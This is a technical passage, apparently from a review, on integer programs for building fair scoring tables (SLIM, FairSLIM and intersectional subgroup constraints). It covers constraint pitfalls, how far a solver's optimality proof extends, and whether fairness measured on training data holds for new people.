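There are three ways to balance the gap against accuracy. Yang and colleagues make t a variable and put a price on it. Their program minimises

(sum of e) / N + ρ × t + small penalties for rows and points,

while keeping the gap between any two groups at or below t. The solver has a reason to make t as small as it can, so t ends up equal to the largest gap.

They derive this objective from a simple model of welfare. Each person loses something if the rule misclassifies them, and everyone, including those classified correctly, also loses an amount proportional to the gap. The weight ρ is how strongly people dislike unequal treatment, on average. If ρ is 0.5, narrowing the gap by one percentage point is worth up to half a point of accuracy. They tested weights from 0.2 to 5 and describe the choice as arbitrary. The program can also weight errors differently.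 In one test with credit data, a false negative counted four times as much as a false positive.

Rouzot and colleagues set t in advance and minimise the errors. Yang and colleagues' supplement includes a version of their program that does the same.

Langlade and colleagues limit the errors and optimise the gap. They first solve SLIM without any penalty for rows to find the lowest possible error rate. They then allow some extra errors and search for the rule with the most extreme gap. Even equally accurate rules can treat groups very differently. For example, if two rules each misclassify 10% of people, but not the same people, they disagree about 20% of all cases.

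Suppose only four rules are worth considering. A positive gap means that the rule flags group 1 more often.

| Rule | Errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | +10 |
| 2 | 23% | −8 |
| 3 | 24% | +6 |
| 4 | 26% | 0 |

With a tolerance of 6 points, the solver chooses rule 3, which has fewer errors than rule 4. With a penalty, it never chooses rule 3, because rule 1 has the lowest objective if ρ is below 0.6 and rule 4 has the lowest if ρ is above 0.6. A weighted sum can skip compromises like rule 3, however finely the user varies the weight. A penalty also doesn't guarantee a limit on the size of the gap, but it has the advantage that the user doesn't need to know beforehand which gaps are achievable.

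If the program allows up to four points more errors than the best rule, rules 1, 2 and 3 qualify, and rule 3 has the smallest gap. But Langlade and colleagues' method would not find it, because its objective keeps the gap's plus or minus sign. Minimising the gap gives rule 2, at −8, and maximising it gives rule 1, at +10. These extremes show how far a rule of acceptable accuracy can favour either group. If both have the same sign, every acceptable rule has a gap in that direction, and the rule with the gap closest to zero is the fairest. If they have opposite signs, as here, there may still be no rule with a gap of zero. To find the smallest gap in either direction, the program should minimise t under two constraints that keep the gap between −t and t.

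| Design | Minimises | User sets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Errors plus weighted gap | Weight ρ | Can skip good compromises and does not cap the gap |
| Tolerance | Errors | Largest gap | May return a very inaccurate rule |
| Loss limit | Gap, with or without its sign | Extra errors | May have no solution if the table must be short |

The last drawback is that a table with few rows may not meet the error limit, because Langlade and colleagues base the limit on the lowest error rate among tables of any length. They place each limit between that rate and the error rate of always predicting the more common outcome. If these rates are 15% and 25%, their 20% setting puts the limit a fifth of the way between them, at 17%. For credit card defaults, for example, no table with nine non-zero coefficients met their strictest limit.

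For each feature, their program also has a yes-or-no variable for every permitted number of points, and at most one of these variables can be 1. The points can therefore come from an uneven list, here 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 and their negatives. The sum of the variables for the non-zero values is the number of rows.

Restricting the points to whole numbers need not widen the gap on the training data. If the range of points is wide enough for Ustun and Rudin's theorem to apply, some table makes the same decisions as a given linear classifier and so has the same gap. Yang and colleagues also extend the corollary about ignoring the people nearest the boundary. Each person ignored can widen the gap in true positive rates by up to one divided by the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group. In the hospital that number is 20, so ignoring one patient could widen the gap by 5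 percentage points.

### Why SLIM's error constraint no longer suffices

SLIM's constraint, M × e ≥ 0.1 − y × total, forces e to be 1 when the rule is wrong, but only the objective keeps e at 0 when the rule is right. If the fairness gap also depends on e, the solver may get a better result by recording errors that the rule does not make.

Suppose 50 of 100 people had the outcome, 10 in group A and 40 in group B. The rule misses 2 of these people in group A and 4 in group B, and classifies everyone else correctly. The program uses equal opportunity with a weight of 0.5.

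| | Real errors only | With four false errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as missed in group A | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Recorded as missed in group B | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Recorded error rate | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Recorded gap | 0.10 | 0 |
| Objective | 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 |

The solver chooses the second column because it has the lower objective. The points are the same in both columns. The program would report a gap of zero for a table with a gap of 10 points.

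Each false error adds 0.01 to the error rate and removes 0.025 from the gap, so false errors improve the objective whenever the weight ρ is above 0.4. This threshold is the share of the 100 people who are in group B and had the outcome. A share cannot exceed 1, so whenever ρ is above 1, false errors improve the objective until the recorded gap is almost closed.

A hard tolerance has the same problem. With a limit of 5 points, two false errors would raise group B's recorded miss rate to 15% and satisfy the constraint. The solver would use them unless it found an actually fairer table that made at most two more errors. Under a loss limit, false errors carry no penalty until they use up the allowance. If the program allowed four extra errors, the solver could record four false ones and leave the table unchanged.

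Langlade and colleagues point out that SLIM's constraint no longer suffices when the objective stops minimising errors, and they add its reverse:

M′ × (1 − e) ≥ y × total

The constraint allows e = 1 only when the rule is wrong, because y × total is positive when the rule is right. For the person with three features in the SLIM example, M′ can be 20.

Totals of exactly zero need separate care. SLIM counts them as errors for everyone, which at worst understates the rule's accuracy. In a fairness constraint, however, this would count a safe patient with a total of zero as flagged, although the printed rule flags only totals above zero. If all totals are whole numbers, two constraints can define f directly:

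total ≤ M × f

total ≥ 1 − M′ × (1 − f)

A total of 1 or more forces f to be 1, and a total of 0 or less forces it to be 0. The program can then calculate the errors from f.

*Generalizing Fair Top-$k$ Selection* (2026) uses a similar two-sided constraint to select a fixed number of candidates with the highest scores. It warns that solvers may return values that are not exactly 0 or 1. A solver might accept 0.00001 as zero. If M is a million, someone with f = 0.00001 can then have a total of 10 and still count as not flagged. If M is 20, the same f allows only 0.0002, which is too small to change a whole-number total.

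Even with the right constraints, the fairness requirement does little to tighten the solver's first bound. In the relaxed problem, f can be a fraction. With M at 20, a patient with a total of 1 can count as anything from 0.05 of a flag to a whole one, so the solver can equalise the group rates without changing any points. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) proves a similar result for programs that fit a regression with a penalty for unfairness. If M is large and the yes-or-no variables can be fractions, the bound is no better than that of a regression that ignores fairness. The solver therefore has to split the problem before its bound reflects how much the fairness requirement worsens the objective.

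The program that Yang and colleagues print includes only SLIM's one-sided constraint, and their supplement does not add the reverse one. They write that the objective will force e to 0 for everyone the rule classifies correctly, but the example above shows that it need not. In four of their nine main comparisons the weight was 5, so false errors would have improved the objective.

Their tables may still be fair. False errors can distort only the solver's record of the training data, while results for new people come from the table itself. On income data with a tolerance of 5 points, the average gap in true positive rates among new people was 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for ordinary SLIM. This may be because the code includes a constraint that the paper omits, or because the solver recorded few false errors. Anyone who uses the printed program can check for false errors by applying the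 finished table to the training data and comparing its errors with the sum of e.

The variable t has a similar weakness: the constraints prevent it from being smaller than the gap but allow it to be larger. Yang and colleagues allow for people who prefer a larger gap and therefore have a negative weight. If the average weight were negative, the solver would set t to its maximum of 1 for every table, and the real gap would have no influence. A program for finding the largest gap also needs an upper limit on t, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* adds one.

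### More than two classes

In Rouzot and colleagues' program for several classes, every person has one prediction variable per class, and exactly one of these must be 1. For class k and every other class j, the program requires

total for k − total for j ≥ −M × (1 − f for k).

If f for class k is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so no other class can have a higher total. The married graduate in the customer example had her highest total, 18, for A. Putting her in C, where she had 11, would require 11 − 18 to be at least zero, so her f for C must be 0. To break ties, the program subtracts a small amount that is larger for classes later in the list, so the earlier class wins.

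The fairness constraints use the prediction variables, so recorded errors that did not occur cannot hide a gap between groups. The error variables appear only in the objective, so a one-sided constraint on them is enough. The program can minimise either the overall error rate or the sum of the error rates in each class. The second option prevents a large class from dominating. In one data set, 77% of the wines were of medium quality, so a rule that labelled every wine medium would be 77% accurate.

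The extra classes make the program much larger. For all 6,665 customers and four segments, the program has 26,660 prediction variables and 79,980 constraints that compare totals. M must also be larger, because each constraint compares two totals. If a person has three features and all points range from −9 to 9, each total lies between −36 and 36, so the difference can reach 72.

The fairness criteria apply to each class separately. For segment A, being assigned to A counts as being flagged, and truly belonging to A counts as having the outcome. Equalized odds therefore requires four linear constraints per class.

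Rouzot and colleagues apply these criteria only to classes that the user marks as sensitive, those with a large effect on people's lives. This avoids unnecessary constraints, which can reduce accuracy, but it can also miss unequal treatment in unmarked classes. Suppose a bank can approve applicants, refuse them or refer them to an adviser. It approves the same share of creditworthy men and women, but refuses the other creditworthy women and refers the other creditworthy men. If only approval is marked as sensitive, equal opportunity holds. The comparison would include the wrongful refusals if the user marked refusal as sensitive and required equalized odds.

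A stricter version of equalized odds compares groups for every pair of true and predicted classes. It therefore distinguishes a member of class A whom the rule puts in class B from one whom it puts in class C. With four classes, this version needs 16comparisons, while the one that Rouzot and colleagues use needs at most 8.

Separate columns of points also make a rule longer and harder to use. In *MISS*, Grzeszczyk, Trzciński and Sitek (2024) instead build a single scoring table for all the classes.

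### Which denominator?

The equal opportunity constraint that Rouzot and colleagues print does not match their definition. The definition compares true positive rates, which divide the number of correctly recognised members of a class by the number of true members, but the printed constraint divides by the size of the whole group.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group, with 20 true members of the class in one and 60 in the other. If the rule recognises half of the true members in each group, the true positive rates are equal, but the printed constraint would compare 10/100 with 30/100 and show a gap of 20 points. The constraint can also miss a real gap. If the rule recognises 20 true members in each group, the constraint compares 20/100 with 20/100, even though the true positive rates are 100% and 33%.

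The predictive equality constraint has the same problem, and so does equalized odds, which combines the equal opportunity and predictive equality constraints. For equal opportunity, Yang et al. and Langlade et al. correctly divide by the number of people with the outcome. Statistical parity is unaffected because its rate covers the whole group. The trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that Rouzot et al. plot are also unaffected, since they use statistical parity.

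If the code used the printed constraint and a quarter of each group belonged to segment A, the 0.57-point gap reported in the customer table would actually be about 2.3 points, more than twice the tolerance.

A misprint seems more likely. Another of the paper's constraints appears to contain one too. It should make negative points count towards the limit on rows, but as printed it repeats the constraint for positive points. The customer table contains several negative points and still keeps to its limit of four rows per segment, so the code probably had the correct version. The denominators may also be correct in the code, but until someone checks it, users should recalculate the true positive rates from the finished table.

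## How can the program protect many groups and their intersections?

A rule can treat men and women alike, and younger and older people alike, yet treat younger women differently from younger men. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and its rule flags these numbers for urgent treatment.

| | Under 50 | 50 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Men | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
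| Both sexes | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

A program with one constraint for sex and one for age would detect no gap, although the rule flags younger men three times as often as younger women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case, a classifier that selects all Black men and all white women but nobody else. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it selects half of each race and half of each sex.

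A scoring rule with race and sex as its only features cannot put Black men and white women above the cut-off while keeping Black women and white men below it. The scores of a Black man and a white woman have the same sum as the scores of a Black woman and a white man, so if the first two are both above the cut-off, at least one of the others is too. But a rule with other features can come close to this pattern if those features are common in some combinations of race and sex and rare in others.

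Intersectional fairness extends the comparison to groups defined by several attributes at once. A group's description can require "yes" for an attribute, require "no" or leave the attribute out, so each yes-or-no attribute triples the number of descriptions. Ten attributes give 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, not counting the group of everyone. Of these, 1,024 specify all ten attributes, and in a data set of 10,000 people they contain fewer than ten people each on average. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares the populations of Hawaii and Maine on 14 attributes, some with many values, which give 5.8 billion subgroups for 13,837 people.

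### Comparing only the highest and lowest rates

The program can include every group when the number of groups is modest. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, do this with FairSLIM, a program they tested on prison releases in Catalonia. They use the eight intersections of age (under 30 or not), sex and nationality (national or foreign).

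Eight groups form 28 pairs. Limiting each pair's gap takes two linear constraints, so the program would need 56 constraints for each rate. FairSLIM instead adds two variables, H for the highest group rate and L for the lowest:

L ≤ rate of the group ≤ H, for every group

H − L ≤ t

No two groups can differ by more than the highest and lowest do, so these 17 constraints have the same effect as the 56. With 100 groups, the program needs 201 constraints instead of 9,900.

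FairSLIM has one such pair of variables for false positive rates and another for false negative rates, and minimises the larger of the two gaps. It first runs SLIM to find an accurate table, then allows a set margin of extra error, as Langlade and colleagues do. Unlike their program, it minimises the size of the gap in either direction.

The program needs H and L only for groups defined by every attribute. For example, the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for younger and older women, so it lies between them. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proved the corresponding result for ratios between groups.

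| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Overall | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most of its applicants belong to race 2. Averaging across races can therefore reverse the gap between genders, but the overall gap cannot exceed the 24 points between the highest and lowest rates among the four groups.

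The weakness of this approach is that observed rates in small groups vary by chance. Suppose a rule flags people in 100 groups with the same probability of 40%, and each group has 25 people in the data. The highest and lowest observed rates would typically be almost 50 percentage points apart. A program that forced these rates to be close would be fitting the table to noise. The Catalan data have a milder form of this problem, because only 655 of the 17,542 releases were of women, an average of 164 for each of the four groups of women.

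### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* takes a different approach, designed for millions of subgroups. It uses a measure from Kearns and colleagues that gives less weight to small groups:

weighted gap = subgroup's share of all people × |subgroup's rate − overall rate|

In the hospital, younger women are a quarter of the 400 patients, and the rule flags 20% of them compared with 40% of all patients. Their weighted gap is 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.05. At the overall rate, the rule would have flagged 40 younger women instead of 20, and the difference of 20 patients is 5% of the total. The weighted gap for women as a whole is zero.

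Another version compares false positive rates, and its weight is the share of all people who are in the subgroup and did not have the outcome.

Writing a constraint for every subgroup in advance would be hopeless, so the method adds constraints during the search:

1. The solver looks for an accurate classifier, at first without any fairness constraints, until it finds a candidate.
2. A second integer program takes the candidate's decisions as fixed and looks for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap.
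3. If this gap exceeds the limit, the first program gains a constraint for that subgroup, which rules out the candidate, and the search continues. If no subgroup exceeds the limit, the solver accepts the candidate as the best so far.

RiskSLIM adds its tangents in a similar way. If the second program found younger women in the hospital example and the limit was 0.01, the new constraint would be

0.25 × (patients flagged) / 400 − (younger women flagged) / 400 ≤ 0.01.

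This constraint is linear because the subgroup, and therefore its size, is now fixed. It applies in one direction only, so if a later candidate flagged younger women too often, the search would add the opposite constraint.

The second program has a yes-or-no variable for each value of each attribute, such as "woman" or "under 50". The variable determines whether that value is part of the subgroup's description, and a person belongs to the subgroup if they have all the chosen values. Continuous attributes have to be divided into bands first, and the choice of boundaries can affect which subgroup comes out worst. The solver has to branch only on these variables, and their number doesn't depend on how many people there are. One of the census data sets below needs 27 of them to cover four attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can find such subgroups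 quickly in every case. In tests on samples of 50,000 people, however, the solver found the worst subgroup within ten minutes.

The second program needs only people's attributes and the decisions about them, plus their outcomes if the measure concerns errors, so it can also audit a black-box model. A free toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), offers a closely related search, introduced by Němeček and colleagues, that compares the people the rule flags with those it does not. Younger women are 20 of the 160 flagged patients (12.5%) and 80 of the 240 others (33.3%), a difference of 20.8 points. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that this difference equals the weighted gap divided by the product of the share flagged and the share not flagged, here 0.05 / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.208. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so both searches find the same subgroup.

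The second measure is harder to use in training than the first. It divides by the number of people flagged, which depends on the rule, so it needs extra variables and constraints for every person. With these added, the solver usually failed to find a useful classifier in the time allowed.

### Results on census data

The tests used five data sets from a 2018 US census survey of Californians. Each has a different outcome to predict, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. The last column gives the average number of constraints the search added.

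| Data set | People | Sensitive attributes | Subgroups | Constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Public health coverage | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |
| Mobility | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Travel time | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |

The published subgroup counts omit the groups that specify every attribute. With these included, the income data have 2,309.

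Each run had up to four hours to train a classifier on 10,000 people, with the weighted gap in false positive rates capped at 0.01. The cap was 0.005 for mobility, because the classifier without fairness constraints already met 0.01. No run needed constraints for more than 47 subgroups, even when the search covered a broader class of subgroups defined by weighted sums of attributes.

Few constraints are needed, partly because most subgroups are too small to exceed the limit. A weighted gap of 0.01 corresponds to 100 of the 10,000 people, so a subgroup of 100 or fewer cannot exceed it, whatever the classifier does. Each person belongs to 2¹² = 4,096 subgroups, because a subgroup's description can include or omit each of the 12 attributes. That makes about 41 million memberships in all, so at most 410,000 subgroups can have more than 100 members. Over 99% of the 56 million subgroups in the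 health coverage data could therefore never have needed a constraint. Subgroups also overlap, so a constraint for one often helps others.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest, and negligible on some data sets, but shows the amounts only in charts. The classifiers met the limit almost exactly on the training data but often slightly exceeded it on new people.

The main competitor was GerryFair, by Kearns and colleagues. It sets up a game between a learner, which proposes classifiers, and an auditor, which looks for the subgroup they treat worst. The auditor uses fast regression methods, which may miss that subgroup. When GerryFair and integer programming searched the same broader class of subgroups in samples of 50,000 people, integer programming consistently found subgroups with notably larger weighted gaps. A model could therefore pass GerryFair's audit even though a subgroup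 exceeds the limit.

In training, integer programming often matched or exceeded GerryFair's accuracy and kept to the limit more reliably. On the health coverage data, GerryFair was less accurate and broke the limit even on the training data. It also often ran for almost twice the intended four hours.

These linear classifiers are not scoring rules, because their weights can be any fraction between −1 and 1, and almost all the weights were non-zero in the main tests. In a separate test, a small penalty for each non-zero weight removed 54% of the weights on average, mostly with similar accuracy, but did not cap the number that remained. The fairness constraints use only the decisions, so they would stay the same if the weights had to be small whole numbers. It is untested whether the solver could still find a good scoring table in four hours. FairSLIM produces whole-number points, but for eight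 groups rather than millions.

### Does weighting by size abandon small groups?

If the limit is 0.01 and the training data has 10,000 people, the largest gap the program allows depends on how many people in the subgroup did not have the outcome.

| People without the outcome | Largest gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points |
| 200 | 50 points |
| 100 or fewer | No limit |

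Foulds and colleagues object that weighting each group's gap by its size gives minorities the least protection. In their example, a model gives a positive result to 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's weighted gap is 0.175 if it makes up half the population, but 0.007 if it makes up 1%. The smaller gap would satisfy a limit of 0.01, although the minority is treated just as badly. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

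Kearns and colleagues reply that the weight is statistically necessary, because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate reliably. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* concedes that a method that neglects small groups can't adequately remedy intersectional bias, but argues that checking every subgroup with enough data is still worthwhile.

This reply works for a group of ten but not for a group of 200. If the true false positive rate is 20%, the rate observed among 200 people will usually be within 6 points of it, so chance could hardly explain a gap of 50 points. Because small groups are hard to measure, it is reasonable to set a minimum size and give every group above it the same tolerance. The weight instead loosens the limit gradually as groups get smaller, even when they are large enough to measure well.

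The weight also simplifies the computation. The subgroup's size is a variable in the second program, so an unweighted gap would require dividing by it. Multiplying by the subgroup's share removes the division.

Foulds and colleagues used census income data to test how much the weight matters. They trained one model with a penalty based on the weighted gap and another with one based on the ratio between groups, regardless of group size. The table shows the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same result, calculated first from the models' predicted probabilities and then from their yes-or-no decisions.

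| Model | Accuracy | Ratio, probabilities | Ratio, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 83.9% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Weighted by size | 83.5% | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Not weighted | 81.1% | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The unweighted penalty helped the worst-off groups more, but it cost more accuracy, and much of its advantage disappeared once the probabilities became decisions.

If a developer is worried about particular small groups, the program could combine the two approaches by applying H and L to a short list of those groups and using the search for all the others.

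## What does the solver prove, and does it hold for new people?

Suppose a solver finds a scoring table for the hospital, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points on the gap in true positive rates. The hospital might make three claims about the table:

1. Among the patients in the training data, the gap is at most 5 points.
2. No other permitted table within the tolerance makes fewer errors on those patients.
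3. Among future patients, the gap will be at most 5 points.

Anyone with the data can check the first claim by scoring the patients and counting the flags. This check is useful because one-sided error constraints and rounding inside the solver can make the recorded gap differ from the real one. The second claim needs a proof, which depends on the solver's bound. The third claim is about people whose data was not in the integer program, so it needs statistics and new data.

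### What can an unfinished run show?

Rouzot and colleagues point out that if a solver runs out of time, the best table it has found still meets the limits on length and unfairness, so it may be usable. If that table misclassifies 21% of the training patients and the solver's bound is 16%, a better table within those limits might exist, but none can have a training error rate below 16%. The optimality gap between these two figures concerns accuracy and does not measure how unfair the table is.

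Estimating how much the fairness constraint raises the error rate takes two runs, one with the constraint and one without. Suppose that without it, the best table found misclassifies 18% and the bound is 15%. The lowest possible error rate is then between 15% and 18% without the constraint and between 16% and 21% with it. The constraint could therefore raise the lowest possible error rate by anywhere from zero to 6 points, although the error rates of the best tables found, 21% and 18%, differ by 3 points.

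A claim that no fair rule exists depends on the solver's lower bound. Suppose the program minimises the gap between groups under a limit on errors, and after an hour the smallest gap found is 6 points and the lower bound is 2. The hospital can rule out a gap of 1 point but not a gap of 3, which a longer search might find. If the solver runs out of time without finding any table, that doesn't prove that none exists, because the solver must first rule out every branch. Langlade and colleagues finished all their runs, so they proved that, for the people in their training samples, no table with nine non-zero coefficients met their strictest error limit.

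In Singh and Castillo's study, FairSLIM measures its margin of extra error from SLIM's table, but SLIM's search had not finished. If a more accurate table exists, some of the accepted tables have more extra error than the margin allows. Their main positive finding still holds, because a table with a smaller gap and similar accuracy exists whether or not it is the best one.

### How large a problem can a solver finish?

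| Study | People | Features | Time limit per run | Hardware | Proved optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouzot and colleagues, artificial data | 800 | 6 | 1 hour | 1 core | Yes |
| The same, wine | 6,497 | 25 | 1 hour | 1 core | Nearly, with gaps below 0.1% |
| The same, customers | 6,665 | 29 | 1 hour | 1 core | Not stated |
| Langlade and colleagues | 500 | 21 to 36 | 1 hour of processor time, with restarts | 16 threads | Yes |
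| *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* | 10,000 | Not stated | 4 hours | 16 cores | Not stated |
| Singh and Castillo | 10,135 | 43 | 4 hours for SLIM, 2 for FairSLIM | Not stated | No |

Rouzot and colleagues trained on four-fifths of each data set at a time. Their optimality results come from runs that limited the number of rows but not the gap between groups, so they are only indirect evidence about fair tables.

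A table is harder to prove optimal when the data cover more people, because each adds a yes-or-no variable, but the difficulty also depends on how predictable the outcome is. CPLEX proved SLIM's table for the 8,124 mushrooms optimal within ten minutes. A few features separate almost all the poisonous mushrooms from the edible ones, so the lowest possible error rate is close to zero, where the solver's lower bound starts. Reoffending is much harder to predict. SLIM's tables misclassified about 24% of the Catalan training releases, so to prove such a table optimal, the solver would have to raise its bound from zero to almost 24%.

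Large point values make this harder. FairSLIM allows 0 to 9, 25, 50 or 100 points per feature, and an intercept between -100 and 100. For someone who did not reoffend and has ten features at full value, the big-M constant must be about 1,100. If this person's total is one point too high, that counts as only about a thousandth of an error in the relaxed problem. If the points and the intercept were capped at 9, the constant would be about 99 and the same mistake would count as about a hundredth of an error.

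Several techniques help:

- **Warm starts.** A table with eight rows also satisfies a limit of nine, so the solver can start from it when the limit is relaxed. Langlade and colleagues reused tables in this way when a run failed to finish, and needed at most five rounds. A warm start gives the solver a good table immediately, which helps it discard branches, but does not itself raise the bound.
- **Merging identical people.** Using one decision variable for everyone with the same features helps most when there are few features with few values each. With 43 features, few people are likely to match exactly.
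- **Fixing obvious decisions.** Ustun and Rudin first solve an easier problem, such as one with a smooth loss. They then solve it again for each person, forcing the opposite decision about that person. If this raises the loss beyond a set margin, every optimal table must make the original decision, so the full program can leave that person out.

The last technique needs care when there are fairness constraints. A fair table may have a higher loss than an unconstrained one, and the margin must still be wide enough to include every optimal table. The people left out still count towards their groups' rates, so the program should fix their decisions and include them in those rates.

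Better solvers will help too. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* cites an improvement of about 22% a year from algorithms alone, which compounds to a factor of seven over ten years. But the number of branches can double with each additional person, so better solvers may still not finish problems the size of the Catalan one.

Waiting for the solver to prove that a rule is optimal may not be worthwhile. In all ten of Singh and Castillo's SLIM runs, most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. This suggests that further searching would bring little, although a solver can go hours without progress before finding a better rule.

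### Why a small training gap says little

Suppose 100 people in one group and 400 in the other had the outcome, and the rule catches about 80% of each. If the rule was fixed before anyone saw these people, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.045.

An observed gap of 1 point therefore has a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. The smaller group causes most of the uncertainty. Even with an unlimited number of people in the larger group, the standard error would still be 4 points.

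The solver makes this worse by choosing the table after seeing the data. A table with a true gap of 10 points has only about a 1.5% chance of showing a gap within 1 point of zero in such a sample, which would be reassuring if the table had been chosen in advance. But if the solver can choose among 1,000 equally accurate tables with true gaps of 10 points, about 15 of them will look this fair on average, and the fairness constraint will rule out the rest.

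Neural networks have the same problem. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) used the COMPAS data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, to test several methods of training them to be fair. With every method, the networks were less fair to new people than to the people in the training data, especially when the training sample was small. The gap should be smaller for scoring tables because they are much less flexible.

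Ustun and Rudin give a bound that shows how much this helps. If there are K possible tables and N people in the training data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every table satisfies

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((log K + log(1/δ)) / 2N).

The logarithms are natural. With ten features, an intercept and points from −5 to 5, there are 11¹¹ possible tables. For 1,000 people and 95% confidence, the last term is 12 percentage points. Allowing at most five rows reduces the number of tables from 285 billion to about 300 million, but the term only falls to 11 percentage points because the bound depends on the logarithm of K.

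The same reasoning applies to a true positive rate if N is the number of people in the group who had the outcome. For the groups of 100 and 400, the bound allows the true gap to differ from the training gap by up to 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 24,600 people with the outcome in each group. The bound covers the worst case, so real differences are usually much smaller, but it cannot guarantee that a table trained on a few hundred people will remain fair for new people.

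### A proof about 500 people

Small samples make proofs easier but less informative. Langlade and colleagues trained on only 500 people so that the solver could finish. For credit card defaults, they call it "certifiably inevitable" that any table with at most nine non-zero coefficients that meets their 10% error limit will predict default more often for women than for men.

This conclusion rests on the largest achievable gap in the other direction, which averaged −0.9 points over five random samples, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. With an average so close to zero and a spread that large, the gap must have been positive in at least one sample, meaning that an acceptable table there predicted default more often for men. Each proof is valid for its own 500 people, but together the proofs do not show that the disadvantage to women is inevitable among the 29,986 clients in the full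 data set.

### Checking and tightening

The simplest remedy is to keep some people out of the training data and calculate the gap for them once the table is final. The number of tables the solver searched then no longer matters, and only ordinary sampling error remains. With true positive rates near 80%, about 500 people with the outcome in each group are enough for a 95% margin of 5 points, compared with the 24,600 needed under the bound.

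A hospital may not have even this much data. With 100 people in one group and 400 in the other, a held-out gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of more than 5 points. With 1,000 in each group, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true gap is below 5 points if the observed gap was at most about 2. It should report this kind of interval rather than just whether the observed gap met the tolerance.

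The hospital must also not use the held-out people's data to design the table. If it trains tables at 20 different tolerances and picks the one that looks fairest on the held-out data, it has used those people for fitting and needs a third set of people for the final check.

Another remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the one the hospital wants to meet. In the census tests in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, the worst subgroup's weighted gap on 10,000 new people was mostly less than 1.5 times the training limit. If this held elsewhere, training at two-thirds of the desired limit would usually be enough.

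That ratio may not hold for other data. The measure gives little weight to small subgroups, whose rates vary most, so an unweighted gap could grow by much more. However, the test used the worst subgroup found in the new data, and the largest of many noisy gaps tends to overstate the true one.

The same tests suggest that protecting more subgroups is another way to build in a margin. When the program protected the broader class of subgroups defined by weighted sums of attributes, the classifiers usually met the original limit on new people too, because protecting the extra groups left some slack for the simpler ones.

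A developer can also calculate the margin from the group sizes. A rate's standard error is largest when the rate is 50%, so for groups of 100 and 400 people the standard error of the gap is at most 5.6 percentage points. A hospital that wants a gap below 10 points would have to train with a tolerance of about 0.8 points to allow for sampling error alone at 95% confidence. The margin does not depend on the table, so the constraint stays linear. But the margin does not account for fitting, so a held-out check is still necessary, and such a strict tolerance could greatly reduce accuracy.

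### When the population changes

The people held out for testing usually come from the same place and period as the training data, but future patients may not. How much this matters depends on what changes and on the fairness criterion. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies the case where the groups' base rates change but people with the same outcome still have the same mix of features. Suppose the share of group 2 that is in danger doubles in the made-up hospital.

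| Group 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In danger | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% |
| Share flagged | 27% | 39% |
| Precision | 56% | 77% |
| Misclassified | 17% | 19% |

The true and false positive rates are calculated separately for people with and without the outcome, so equal opportunity and equalized odds are unaffected. The statistical parity gap falls from 23 points to 11, although the rule is the same. A fall in the base rate would have widened the gap.

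The hospital can detect such a change before it knows who was in danger. The share flagged is 0.75p + 0.15(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so if the rule starts flagging 39% of the group, p must be 40%. The 2026 paper applies similar estimation techniques within each group. They work only if the error rates have stayed the same.

The Catalan data show that this can fail. Singh and Castillo tested their models on people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended within five years, compared with about 55% in the training data. The training figure is higher partly because the data include only reoffenders from the 2015 to 2018 releases, as nobody could yet know who else would stay out of prison for five years. SLIM's false positive rate rose from about 26% to 43%, while its false negative rate fell from 22% to 17%. A change in the base rate alone would have left both rates about the same, and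 ordinary overfitting would tend to raise both, so people with the same outcome probably had different features in 2019.

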